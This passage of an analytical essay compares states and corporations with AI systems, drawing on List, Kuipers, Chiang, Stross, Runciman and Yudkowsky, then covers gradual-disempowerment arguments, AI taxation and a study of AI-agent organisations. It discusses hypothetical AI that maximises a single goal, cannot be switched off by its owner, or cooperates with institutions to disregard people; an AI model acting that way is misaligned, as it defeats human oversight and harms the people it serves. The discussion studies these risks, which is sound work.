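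Blaming a company also carries the practical risk that prosecutors will charge nobody in it, as happened when GM settled. List and Pettit hold that a group's responsibility adds to its members' responsibility rather than replacing it, but a prosecutor short of time may pursue only the company. A fine works on a company because the company wants money, but an AI system might have no goal that a fine would affect, which matters for List's proposals for regulation.

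List treats moral status separately from responsibility. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. In his view, the strong kind that people have depends on phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be that creature. He had argued in 2015 that group agents probably lack it, partly because the members of even a close-knit organisation share far less information than the parts of a single brain do. A company can have duties and some legal rights, such as the right to own property, but those rights must therefore be justified by what they do for people. If an AI system ever became conscious, it might have a stronger claim to moral status than any company, but in 2021 List considered this very hypothetical.

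This conclusion depends on a theory of consciousness, and none is well established. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if consciousness is purely physical, the United States is probably conscious, since its people exchange a great deal of information and respond to events together. Most readers take this as a reason to doubt one of his premises. If List is right, a state or company that fights to survive after it has stopped benefiting anyone has no claim of its own to continue, though its staff may still have a claim to their wages and pensions.

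## States and corporations compared with artificial intelligence (1997–2023)

List compared groups with AI systems by checking both against the same definition of an agent. Other writers had been making the comparison since the 1990s, mostly to predict how AI would behave. People have lived with states and companies for centuries, so if these are artificial agents too, their record might help. Some writers concluded that companies were the real danger. Their critics replied that companies lack most of the abilities that would make AI dangerous.

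### Leviathan as a network

The historian of technology George Dyson began his 1997 book *Darwin Among the Machines* with Hobbes. According to Suber's *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, the book argues that all intelligence is collective. A human mind emerges from unintelligent neurons, and Dyson thought a global intelligence was emerging in the same way from the growing connections among people and machines. He read *Leviathan* as an early description of something similar. In a passage that Runciman (2023) quotes in *The Handover*, he called Hobbes's state "a diffuse, distributed, artificial organism", closer to a computer network than to a single thinking machine.

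Dyson wrote in *Retrospect — Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (Make, 2009) that *Leviathan* suggested an artificial intelligence would stand between God and humankind. Runciman rejects this reading, because he sees Hobbes's state as something that acts on a vast scale but doesn't think.

Dyson's wider thesis doesn't depend on Hobbes. Dyson (1997), in an excerpt from *Darwin Among the Machines*, describes an experiment that the mathematician Nils Barricelli ran in 1953 on an early computer in Princeton. Barricelli put random numbers, drawn from a shuffled pack of cards, into a memory of 512 cells. A number could reproduce only if different numbers were present. Over thousands of generations, groups of numbers formed that reproduced together and repaired themselves when he removed digits at random. Barricelli thought evolution as a whole showed a kind of intelligence. He pointed out that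 nobody calls a person unintelligent just because a single neuron needs no intelligence to do its job.

He was right that a whole can be intelligent when its parts are not, but this doesn't tell us which wholes are intelligent. His numbers repaired damage without representing anything, so they fail List's conditions for agency. Dyson's global network raises the same doubt. A reviewer for Salon (1997) complained that Dyson never made clear how routers and data add up to a new intelligent species, and Suber, who liked the idea, thought Dyson had given it too little support. A state or a company is a better candidate than the internet because it has procedures for settling what it believes and what it will do.

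### Companies as artificial creatures

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, argues that companies are artificial agents. He uses a leading AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. That definition includes thermostats, so it would be surprising if it excluded companies. But Kuipers also argues that companies have goals, make plans, store knowledge in files and in their employees' skills, and draw conclusions through set procedures, which brings his view close to List's.

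His best example is Apple, which pushed out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Kuipers argues that this could not have happened if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent. He grants that the event can look like office politics among senior managers. But he thinks such politics is also how a company makes decisions, much as competition between signals in a brain ends with one neuron firing and the rest falling silent. The example shows that a large company is distinct from its most powerful member, but not that Apple was distinct from the managers who won. French's example of Gulf and the uranium cartel has the same weakness.

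Kuipers thinks companies have a drive to survive, because those that failed to gather and protect wealth have disappeared. On his reading, even "increasing shareholder value" means increasing the company's assets, and the company must persuade its shareholders to leave those assets in place. Yet the court rulings he describes suggest the drive is fairly weak. Once the sale of a Delaware company is inevitable, its directors must get the best price for the shareholders, even if the buyer plans to absorb the company and close its offices. Boards often recommend such sales themselves.

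Kuipers doubts that companies are conscious, and infers that they cannot feel shame or guilt, which make many people behave decently when the law does not require it. Like List, he thinks a company can still draw on its employees' consciences. He therefore rejects the idea that companies are bound to behave like psychopaths, though he thinks some do.

In 2012 Kuipers thought there was very little risk of intelligent robots taking over the world. He worried more that companies would come to keep people the way people keep chickens and dairy cows, though he did not think this inevitable. He also noted that companies count wages as a cost when they measure productivity, so they can often improve the figure by employing fewer people. He wrote that, in the extreme case, one could imagine a financial company with no human workers or even shareholders. Locke and Olson had also compared subjects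 to livestock, but the rulers they described needed their subjects.

### Slow AIs

In December 2017 two science-fiction writers argued that people who feared AI should look at companies first. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with an example from Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. Musk imagined an AI given the harmless task of picking strawberries, which keeps redesigning itself to pick more and eventually destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang replied that technology companies already pursue growth in this way. He thought their owners had created "a devil in their own image" when they imagined a terrible AI (quoted in Salon, 2017). He argued that both the AI and the companies lacked insight, by which he meant the ability to step back and ask whether a goal still makes sense.

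Even if Chiang is right about why this fear appeals to people who run technology companies, a fear that comes from a guilty conscience can still be justified. If these companies do pursue growth regardless of the harm, that is also a reason to worry about AI, because they decide what their AI systems learn to do.

Charles Stross made the comparison more literal. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, he said that artificial intelligence had arrived sometime between 1553 and 1844, in the form of "the very old, very slow AI's we call corporations". He compared them to a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and that would turn the whole solar system into paperclips if it could. In the notation *U* = *G* + *wW*, the maximiser's *G* is the number of paperclips and its *w* is zero.

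Stross distinguished a company's overt goal from its implicit one. Tesla's overt goal is to make electric cars, and SpaceX's is to put cargo into orbit. Their implicit goal, like every other company's, is revenue, which he said companies need as mammals need to breathe. A company usually earns revenue by pursuing its overt goal, but sometimes changing the law is an easier way to bring in money. It keeps workers only as long as they do the job better than software would, and it can dispense with a chief executive who damages it.

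The comparison with breathing fits companies better than Stross intended, because mammals die without air but don't try to breathe as much as possible. A company likewise needs enough revenue to stay in business, which is Alchian's point about positive profits, but it can pursue other goals too. The retail chains that charged the same price everywhere gave up money for years and survived. So Stross has a good argument that companies cannot ignore revenue, but a weaker one that they maximise it.

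Stross's main example was the car. He conceded that carmakers alone don't fit the comparison, so he added the oil, road-building and insurance industries. He argued that together they form a system that maximises its own growth and kills about one and a quarter million people a year. The death toll is real, but these industries have no common procedure for forming beliefs or making decisions. Buying from one another and sometimes lobbying for the same laws does not make them an agent. Stross also mentioned that Ernest Marples, the British transport minister who oversaw the closure of many railway lines in the 1960s, had grown rich from shares in motorway builders. If those shares influenced Marples, his own greed explains the closures at least as well as any goal of the car industry.

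In 2017, Stross saw little evidence that self-directed AI was coming soon. That view is harder to hold now that companies sell AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

### Runciman's First Singularity

David Runciman developed the comparison most fully. He presented it to AI researchers in a conference talk, *States, corporations, thinking machines* (2017), and then to general readers in *The Handover*. In the book, he argues that modern states and corporations are superhuman machines, which people have been building since the seventeenth century.

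He uses an exercise from management training to explain how people can be the parts of a machine. A group must cross an imaginary river on pieces of paper that are too far apart for anyone to cross alone. The members have to agree on a plan and combine their strength to help one another across. In the exercise the same people do both, but elsewhere one group can supply the strength while another makes the decisions. The migrants who built the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup in Qatar had no say in the work and little protection from its dangers, while the architects and managers who made the decisions did not risk their own safety.

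Runciman thinks modern states and companies have more in common with smart machines than with their ancient predecessors, because people can replicate them. The Roman state lasted for centuries, but others found it hard to reproduce elsewhere. A modern state or company has a form that can work anywhere, with any staff. Denmark and South Korea differ in most ways, he writes, but both are so prosperous that they must have something in common. As this form spread, economies that had barely grown for millennia began to grow fast, and life expectancy more than doubled.

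Writers on technology use "the Singularity" for a future point at which advances in machines change what it is to be human. Runciman uses "the First Singularity" for the earlier change that states and companies helped to bring about. His evidence for their role is a rough match in timing, and he acknowledges that people also credit science, industry, capitalism and luck. He claims only that modern states and corporations "facilitated" the change, which is hard to dispute but leaves open how much of it they caused.

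His example also doesn't settle what the replicable form is good for. North Korea has ministries, an army and replaceable officials too, and it began with much the same population and culture as South Korea. People can copy a state's institutions without copying its goals or the limits on its rulers. If anything, this makes the comparison with AI more worrying, because bad designs can be copied as easily as good ones.

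States and companies later funded and built AI, so a Second Singularity would take place in a world they already dominate. Runciman expects them to compete for control of it. He also raises a worse possibility, that states, corporations and AI will cooperate and disregard human beings. He argues that all three are inhuman and may have more in common with each other than with us. Until now states and companies have had to be made up of people, but thinking machines may change that.

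The stronger part of Runciman's argument is about how much governments need people. A government that uses computers to watch its citizens, collect its taxes and run its weapons depends on fewer people, so fewer people are in a position to refuse. This can happen without a common nature or a plan to exclude everyone else. The part about similarity is weaker because having a lot in common is not a reason to cooperate. Two carmakers can be alike in almost every way and still try to take each other's customers.

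Runciman thinks individuals are too weak on their own to simply side with humanity against machines, so they must choose which artificial agents give them "the best chance of still being us". Smith's favourable review, *Cyborgs Old & New*, takes this to mean that states and corporations are also the best means of restraining AI. But Smith points out that both already use AI in ways that reduce people's freedom, so people would have to repair these institutions first.

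### The people behind the machine

Other reviewers liked the book less. In *David Runciman's armchair politics*, Oliver Eagleton (2023) objects most to the word "we". Runciman writes that we built these machines and handed control to them, and Eagleton asks whether "we" includes the Indians who died because of British colonial rule or the Native Americans whom settlers massacred. He argues that the state served "a specific class" by forcing open markets and securing cheap labour, and was never an independent machine. The result, he writes, was "Not a handover, but a smash-and-grab". If he is right, calling the state a machine conceals the people who make its decisions and take the profits.

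Runciman could answer that he compares institutions to machines partly to make them easier to hold to account. He warns that if we overlook how states and companies differ from us, we risk "letting them off the hook" for the choices they make. He lists colonial exploitation among the horrors they have caused, and he describes boards that protect themselves at others' expense when a company is in trouble. An institution can be like a machine even if people run it and only some people benefit from it.

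He could add that a ruling class needs an organisation. The East India Company kept collecting money from Bengal while its shareholders and officials changed many times. Greed explains why they wanted the money, but a few thousand people could extract it from millions, and others could carry on when they died, only because the Company had charters, ranks, accounts and an army.

This is a good answer to the charge that the comparison *must* hide people, but Runciman sometimes uses it in a way that does. If states and corporations destroy the world, he writes, "it won't really be us who did it". GM's staff kept the ignition switch outside the recall process for 20 months, and it would be odd to say that they didn't really do it. Runciman also writes that the people who make up Hobbes's state "join in willingly". Hobbes saw it that way, but it is untrue of most people conquered by an empire,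 so Eagleton's objection about consent stands.

Eagleton also complains that Runciman never defines "artificial" and often seems to mean only "collective". Orchestras are also collective, but people don't fear them. Replicability gives Runciman a narrower meaning, but Eagleton doubts that as well. He argues that feudalism also spread over much of the world, and that the British and Bolivian states arose from quite different histories of conquest and revolution. This weakens Runciman's account of history more than his comparison with AI, which requires only that an institution can keep working when its people change.

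### Superhuman at some kinds of work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, thinks comparing corporations with AI misleads people about machines. In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, published on Arbital, he disputes the claim that companies are already superintelligences, meaning agents much more capable than any human. He accepts the claim only for work that can be divided into many parts. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can each work on a piece.

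Some work can't be divided among many people the way designing an airliner can. Yudkowsky argues that if a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have found its best player and let her play. Adding colleagues would hardly have improved her moves, so the company would still have lost to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who chose their moves by voting online. Yudkowsky thinks that company strategy is more like playing Go than designing an airliner, and that many companies act less cleverly than their own chief executives.

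Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, illustrated the limit with a simple model. Each person in a company suggests one idea, and the company uses the best one. The quality of the ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best idea averages about 131 with ten people, 150 with a hundred and 165 with a thousand, so the first ninety extra people add about 19 points and the next nine hundred add only 15. Miles gives lower averages, but they level off in the same way.

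Miles considers even this model too generous to companies, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and the company may not recognise the best one. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake but that proved close to decisive. A committee of experts would probably have rejected such a move if an employee had suggested it.

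The model leaves out the way people build on one another's ideas. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. That may be so, but Einstein used geometry that mathematicians had developed over the previous decades, and no one person could have done all of that work. A commenter on the article argued that ordinary minds, if organised cleverly enough, might think more deeply together than any of them could alone. Science as a whole is some evidence for this, but it took centuries, and few companies are organised anything like it.

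Yudkowsky uses these differences to warn against two mistakes. The first is to argue that superintelligent AI would be no more dangerous than companies, which assumes that it would share their limits. The second is to change the subject by calling companies "the real danger" without first giving a reason to think that AI is harmless or unlikely. Chiang and Stross come close to the second mistake, though a reader can accept everything they say about companies and still worry about AI.

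### What carries over to AI

If companies are safe partly because of some limit on what they can do, their record is reassuring about AI only if AI has the same limit. One such limit is speed. Miles distinguishes how much work a system gets through from how quickly it responds. A disk sent by post can deliver more data in a week than a slow internet connection, but none of it arrives for days. Companies similarly do a great deal at once but must wait for people to read, meet and agree. Miles thinks this is a large part of why governments, which are also slow, manage to control them. AI can both get through a great deal of work and respond fast, so the comparison supports concern, especially about harm it could do through computers alone. It would still have to wait when it needs someone to build a factory or test a drug.

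Copying also gives AI an advantage. Kuipers noted that companies, unlike human beings, are easy to create, split and merge, and that people can set up dummy companies to hide who is responsible. But a new branch still needs staff, who will differ from those at the old one. An AI system is software, so its owner can run an exact copy wherever there is suitable hardware. This is a reason to worry about how fast a harmful system could gain power, but it is not evidence that the system would be harmful. If every copy shares a fault, the system's makers can at least correct it everywhere at once.

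Yudkowsky expects copies of an AI to cooperate perfectly, whereas people in a company have different aims. An executive may pass up a profitable plan because she fears prosecution or wants to go home. Even tobacco companies, he writes, consist of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. These mixed motives weaken Chiang's and Stross's argument, which treats companies as single-minded and expects AI to be the same. But they are no reason to worry less about AI, because a machine might lack them. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser lacks them because he defines it that way, and whether a real AI system does depends on how its makers trained it. So, on unity of purpose, the comparison neither supports nor weakens concern about AI.

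The limit on the quality of a company's best idea matters because a rival or regulator has a fair chance of anticipating a plan that some person thought of and others recognised as good. AlphaGo's move suggests that AI need not have this limit, at least in a game with fixed rules. Politics and business may leave less room for brilliance, because so much depends on luck and on facts that nobody knows. If they do leave room for it, past success in restraining companies gives little reason to expect that people could restrain an AI that is better at strategy than any of us, and the comparison again supports concern.

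The law restrains companies partly by threatening the people in them. Yudkowsky observes that if a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the company would gain most of the benefit while the people who arranged it risked prison. Companies also have to deal with governments, customers and other companies as large as they are. These restraints have gaps, as the GM and DuPont cases show.

Threats of punishment may not affect an AI system, but its owner can switch it off without a trial, and a court can punish the owner for what the system does. The experience of regulating companies therefore weakens concern a little about AI that a company firmly controls. The same experience supports concern about a system that its owner could not switch off, because punishing the owner would not stop the harm.

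States and companies have also always needed people. A company is in trouble if its engineers resign or its customers leave, and so is a government if its soldiers refuse to fire. AI systems need people too, for now, to make their chips, run their power stations and repair their data centres. But a system that does an employee's work does not strike, resign or talk to a journalist, so whoever controls it has fewer people to persuade. This is a reason for concern about AI even if it never has harmful goals of its own, because the state or company using it may have them.

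## What happens when institutions need people less (2025–2026)

A government or company that replaces its staff with AI has fewer people to persuade, and may have less reason to treat people well. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument that people could lose control of the economy, the state and culture without anyone seizing power or any AI system disobeying its owner. Managers, officials and customers would each reasonably choose AI because it was cheaper or better, and over many such decisions people as a whole would lose influence.

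### Why institutions serve people now

The argument starts from the claim that large institutions serve people fairly well but may not go on doing so. The Congo Free State plainly did not serve its people well, and DuPont arguably did not serve its neighbours well. But the claim is fair for most citizens of rich democracies, and the argument requires only that people have something to lose.

Kulveit and colleagues give two explanations for this. People steer institutions on purpose, by voting, suing or buying from somebody else, which the paper calls explicit alignment. (Alignment is how closely a system's behaviour matches what the people concerned want.) Institutions also need people's work and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing. The paper calls this implicit alignment. Suppose a town's hospital may close. Voters can threaten to remove the mayor.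 The town's largest factory may also lobby to keep the hospital open, even without pressure from voters, because sick workers miss shifts. If robots replace the workers, the factory no longer has this reason to help.

The history of taxes and oil gives decent but uneven support to the idea that institutions serve people because they need them. Brandenburg-Prussia's rulers needed taxpayers but conceded little to them, and some Gulf rulers pay for schools and hospitals that bring them no revenue. No modern society has run without human workers, so nobody has seen what happens when institutions stop needing people altogether.

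AI that could do most people's jobs would reduce the need for workers. Kulveit and colleagues think it would also weaken people's deliberate control over institutions. An election removes a president only if officials and soldiers obey the winner, and a boycott hurts a company only if its customers have money to withhold.

They also expect AI to follow existing bad incentives more effectively. At DuPont, executives had to overrule the medical and legal departments to keep using PFOA. If AI systems built to find the most profitable option had done those departments' work, the executives might have met no resistance. But regulators can use AI too, and if that had made DuPont's managers expect to be caught, the incinerator would have been the profitable choice.

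### Richer, but with less say

Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 per cent of American national income goes to labour and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. These figures roughly indicate how much firms need people as workers and as customers. People do not all have equal influence, since a banker earns and spends far more than a cleaner. If AI systems did most of the work, wages would shrink and people would have less to spend. Firms would then make more of what other firms, governments and the owners of AI wanted, such as chips and power stations.

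People could still become richer while this happened. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60. AI raises output to 1,000, and the workers' share falls to 10 per cent. They now receive 100, two-thirds more than before, but their spending directs a much smaller part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment begins when people can no longer get what they need. This can happen even in a growing economy if firms building data centres and robot factories outbid people for land and energy. If food and housing prices tripled, the workers' 100 would buy only as much food and housing as 33 did before.

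The gradual version of the argument depends on people tolerating a relative loss until they are too weak to prevent an absolute one. They plausibly would, because a rising income feels like progress. But a relative loss does not have to lead to an absolute one. British monarchs have lost nearly all their political power since 1700 and still live very comfortably. That is partly because Parliament chooses to keep paying for them, so the example is reassuring only if whoever holds power later is as generous to everybody else.

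### How one loss can lead to another

If wages fall, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this shifts the burden to the state. People who once earned wages would depend on the government's goodwill just as the government came to need them less.

They see similar links between business, politics and culture. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend more on lobbying and campaigns, and the laws they obtain can make them richer. Culture (the ideas, stories and habits people pass on to one another) affects what voters demand and what customers buy. If AI systems write most of the news and keep lonely people company, people have less influence on each other's opinions. People who learn about AI companies from those companies' products may also be slow to notice that anything is wrong.

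These links can also work in the opposite direction. Madison relied on one part of the government to resist another, and people who lose their jobs may vote for tighter rules long before they lose the power to enforce them. European governments eventually responded to the upheaval of the Industrial Revolution with pensions, public schools and unemployment insurance. So Kulveit and colleagues have good reason to say that the economy, the state and culture affect one another, but less reason to expect all three to get worse together. That would happen only if AI weakened voters, workers and protesters faster than the harm provoked them to act.

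### Who would be in control?

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho works out how this could happen. He begins with a television cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt takes over the United States, and suggests that the yogurt may stand for a future human elite rather than a machine. His scenario is a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but bad enough to plan for. It depends on three "amplifiers" that could make AI's effects much larger than those of earlier machines.

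One is economic concentration. Governments that want growth and fear falling behind rivals could exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, and give them money and protection. The companies could then buy their suppliers and many of the firms that use their products. A firm that has dismissed its accountants and reorganised itself around one AI system is in a weak position when the price goes up. AI companies could even cut off a whole country, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. He admits they would have much less power if anyone could build and run such systems cheaply. He thought this had become more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that others could download and run.

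Another amplifier is the breakdown of democratic and egalitarian institutions. Carvalho argues that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because riots and strikes stopped production. Even a feudal lord needed a butcher and a blacksmith. With AI and robots, a rich family might convert its car factory to make household robots, which would grow its food. The family would have no workers to please, and no sales or wages for the state to tax. This example is extreme, since one family could hardly make its own chips. It would have to trade for them, and a state could tax that trade.

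Carvalho's remaining amplifier is a collapse in human productivity. In 2023 Google DeepMind's program AlphaCode 2 outperformed about 85 per cent of entrants in coding competitions, while its predecessor had performed like the median entrant. If results like this discourage enough students from learning to code, the program might beat 95 per cent of the next group without having improved, and employers would have even less reason to hire them. This feedback is possible, but Carvalho does not measure its strength. People have kept learning chess since a computer beat the world champion in 1997, though few of them expected to make a living from it.

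In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare advanced AI to oil. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people make money for them and can threaten their hold on power. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most paid work, would remove the financial reason, much as oil does in a rentier state. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of their series, stresses that the main worry is weaker incentives for society to care about people at all, rather than inequality between them.

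Some work may survive because customers want a human to do it. Parents would probably still want human teachers, for instance. Drago and Laine reply that nobody powerful would have a reason to pay for schools. This seems hasty, since parents with money from any source might pay, and so might a government that answered to them.

The three accounts expect different people to be in control:

| Account | Who holds power | What happens to output |
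|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Possibly no human being | It may keep growing |
| Carvalho | A small economic and political elite | It may shrink as human work and trade disappear |
| Drago and Laine | Governments and owners of AI, at least for a while | It may grow enormously |

Kulveit and colleagues also apply their argument to the powerful. An executive who insists on understanding every decision will be slower than a rival who lets AI decide, so competition may leave owners with titles and little control. The shareholders whom Berle and Means studied also lost control, but that was because there were thousands of them, each with a small stake. An owner who has most of the shares and AI systems that reliably obey him is in a much stronger position. I think Carvalho's elite is more likely if AI systems obey their owners and competition is weak. Where competition is fierce and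 decisions come too fast for anyone to check, even the owners may lose control.

The answer affects what people should try to prevent. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply, offers one person's guess, not based on a model, that the gradual process is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. The essay also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI system that shared their goals might be less selfish and more competent.

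In the notation *U* = *G* + *wW*, such a system would have a high *w*, and would serve people whether or not it needed them. But companies and governments will own most AI systems, and a system that faithfully serves its owner has its owner's *w*. As with Olson's rulers, *w* matters most when the owner does not need other people. The essay also suggests dealing with problems as they emerge. This may well work while voters can still make governments act, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters will keep that power.

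### Votes, shares and oil funds

Votes and rights do not depend on having a job. Retired people produce little for the market, yet in most rich democracies they receive generous pensions and health care, and politicians are afraid to cut either. This is the best everyday evidence against the argument from dependence. It is not conclusive, because pensioners live in states that still need workers, and most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether votes would protect people if almost all of them were in the pensioners' position.

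A government can also make voting and protest less effective. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest and that the purchases helped to suppress further unrest. China did not hold competitive elections to begin with, so this is stronger evidence that AI can protect an existing dictatorship than that it will end a democracy.

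Citizens could live on income from capital instead of wages. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 for each citizen, according to Drago and Laine. At a return of 3 per cent, that pays about $9,000 a year, far less than a Norwegian wage. Higher returns from AI might make such a fund sufficient, but most countries have no comparable fund. Drago and Laine doubt that they will build one, and cite Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler*, which attributes history's large reductions in inequality to war, revolution, state collapse and plague. Even citizens who own shares need courts and police willing to defend their claim.

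Resource-rich states differ greatly in how they treat their citizens. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell from 263 to 109.

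Eibl and Hertog attribute such contrasts to how much rulers fear losing power. Sultan Qaboos of Oman spent his first years in power fighting a rebellion in the province of Dhofar, so he had good reason to buy support. If Eibl and Hertog are right, people can do well under a ruler who does not need their work, as long as they can threaten his hold on power. AI would then be most dangerous when police and soldiers use it, and its effect on offices and factories would matter less than Drago and Laine's comparison with oil suggests.

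Norway is a more encouraging case because it was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Good institutions can evidently survive a large income that citizens did not earn. But oil provides only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue, so the government still depends mostly on its people's work and spending, and no democracy has yet had to manage without that income.

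People may also remain necessary. If machines do nine of the ten tasks in a job almost for free, the person who does the tenth limits how much gets done, and may earn more than before. Carvalho answers that earlier machines mostly replaced muscle, so workers could move to jobs that needed thought, and that AI may leave them no other jobs to move to. Economic models cannot settle this, because the result depends on which tasks the modeller assumes AI cannot do. In one projection by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Drago and Laine reproduce, wages collapse as AI takes over every task. In another, there are some tasks AI cannot do, and wages fall sharply and later recover.

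Slow adoption is a weaker objection, because the argument describes a gradual process. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions, costs and sceptical managers could delay the replacement of workers. That would give people time to prepare, but it would not remove the incentive.

### What the jobs data show

Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff before they dismiss anyone more senior, and American data partly fit this. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to track employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development. It fell by about 16 per cent relative to employment among young people in less exposed jobs, while experienced workers' employment held up. The study counted jobs in each occupation, so a young programmer who became a nurse would add to the fall without being unemployed.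 *Position*, a paper on taxing AI by Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), nevertheless describes the fall as a 16 per cent rise in unemployment.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also found that overall employment was still growing, which is as important as the gap among young workers. They compared workers within the same firms, so a bad year for software companies is unlikely to explain the result. Other changes that affect juniors most, such as firms moving simple programming work abroad, are harder to rule out.

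Wide use of AI has not always changed pay or hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. By 2024 many of these workers used chatbots, often with their employers' encouragement, but the researchers ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 1 per cent. Those chatbots were much less capable than the AI systems of late 2026, which can carry out long tasks by themselves, so the study is better evidence of how slowly workplaces change than of what newer systems will do.

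None of these studies measures whether governments need people. Young programmers can lose jobs while their government depends on taxpayers as much as before. A ruler with automated police and a few very profitable AI companies might stop fearing his citizens even if nearly all of them still had jobs.

Drago and Laine propose a more relevant sign, the sources of government revenue. In 2022, company taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine would worry if that share approached oil's share in Norway (about 30 per cent) or Saudi Arabia (75 per cent). This measure would show whether a government still depended on people's work for its revenue, but not how it treated them, since Norway treats its people well despite its oil revenue.

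### Taxing what machines do

Proposals to stop this process involve dividing the power of AI companies, keeping people useful or replacing lost wages. Carvalho relies mainly on competition policy. He would have regulators look beyond each market and measure how much of the whole economy one person or firm controls, including through chains of part-owned companies like those of the Van Sweringen brothers. This could keep AI companies from dictating prices, but competition would not give companies that need no workers a reason to employ them. Carvalho himself says that only the first of his amplifiers depends on AI companies being able to keep competitors out.

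Drago and Laine want engineers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and to put it in many people's hands. But the same tool can make some workers more productive and replace others. For example, a program that lets one analyst do the work of ten makes her more valuable and may put nine others out of work.

Taxes on AI are meant to replace some of the revenue that governments would lose as wages fell. Irwin and colleagues take a formula from Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of national income:

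(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *ε* measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If *ε* is 0.5 and workers receive 60 per cent of income, labour taxes can raise at most 46 per cent of national income. If the workers' share falls to 20 per cent, the limit falls to 18 per cent.

Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process and providers charge for. With a 10 per cent tax, a provider that bills a customer $1 would pay 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer lives, so Argentina would gain revenue from its citizens' use of an American model. Companies that rent computing power to AI providers would check providers' token counts against their own records. If that failed, the tax office would charge for typical use, as Norway has done with oil companies, or demand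 to inspect the model's workings.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge several problems. Nobody can yet count tokens reliably from outside or calculate typical use, so for now the inspections would be necessary. A firm that runs a free model on its own computers can avoid the tax unless governments keep track of advanced chips. AI companies may move to countries with lower taxes, and the United States has already threatened tariffs over European taxes on its digital companies. They suggest that groups of countries act together, which would make retaliation harder but not impossible.

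Two features of the design weaken it further. The tax would apply only to final customers, not to businesses that use AI to produce something else, to avoid discouraging investment. An accountancy firm that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no tax on the tokens it used. The tax is also a percentage of the bill, so if competition halved the price of a token, the tax on it would halve too. Irwin and colleagues nonetheless expect revenue to stay steady as models become more efficient, because the number of tokens would not change.

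A government that solved these problems could get most of its revenue by taxing AI. Kulveit and colleagues treat such taxes as stopgaps, because they replace people's wages without restoring anyone's need for people. A tax on what consumers spend on AI might do slightly better, because it gives the government a reason to want people to have money to spend. Brennan and Buchanan made a similar argument about petrol taxes and roads. But this works only if people's money comes from somewhere other than the government, since a government that pays a citizen $100 and collects $10 when she spends it is still $90 worse off.

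The tax would also change whom the government had to listen to. If a handful of AI companies paid most of the taxes, they could press their own demands, as Parliament did when Charles I needed money. Carvalho expects they would gain a large say in government spending.

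## Organisations made of AI agents (2025–2026)

Employees sometimes try to stop their company from doing harm. Superiors overruled those who tried at DuPont and GM, but objectors sometimes succeed. A company that replaces its employees with AI agents loses people whose consciences might lead them to object. This might not matter if developers trained every agent to behave decently, and if agents that behave well alone also behave well together.

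### The same model alone and in a team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested this on 12 tasks, giving each task both to a single agent and to an organisation built from the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They define an AI organisation as a set of agents that have different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal. Each agent is a large language model, a program that produces text, with written instructions that give it a role.

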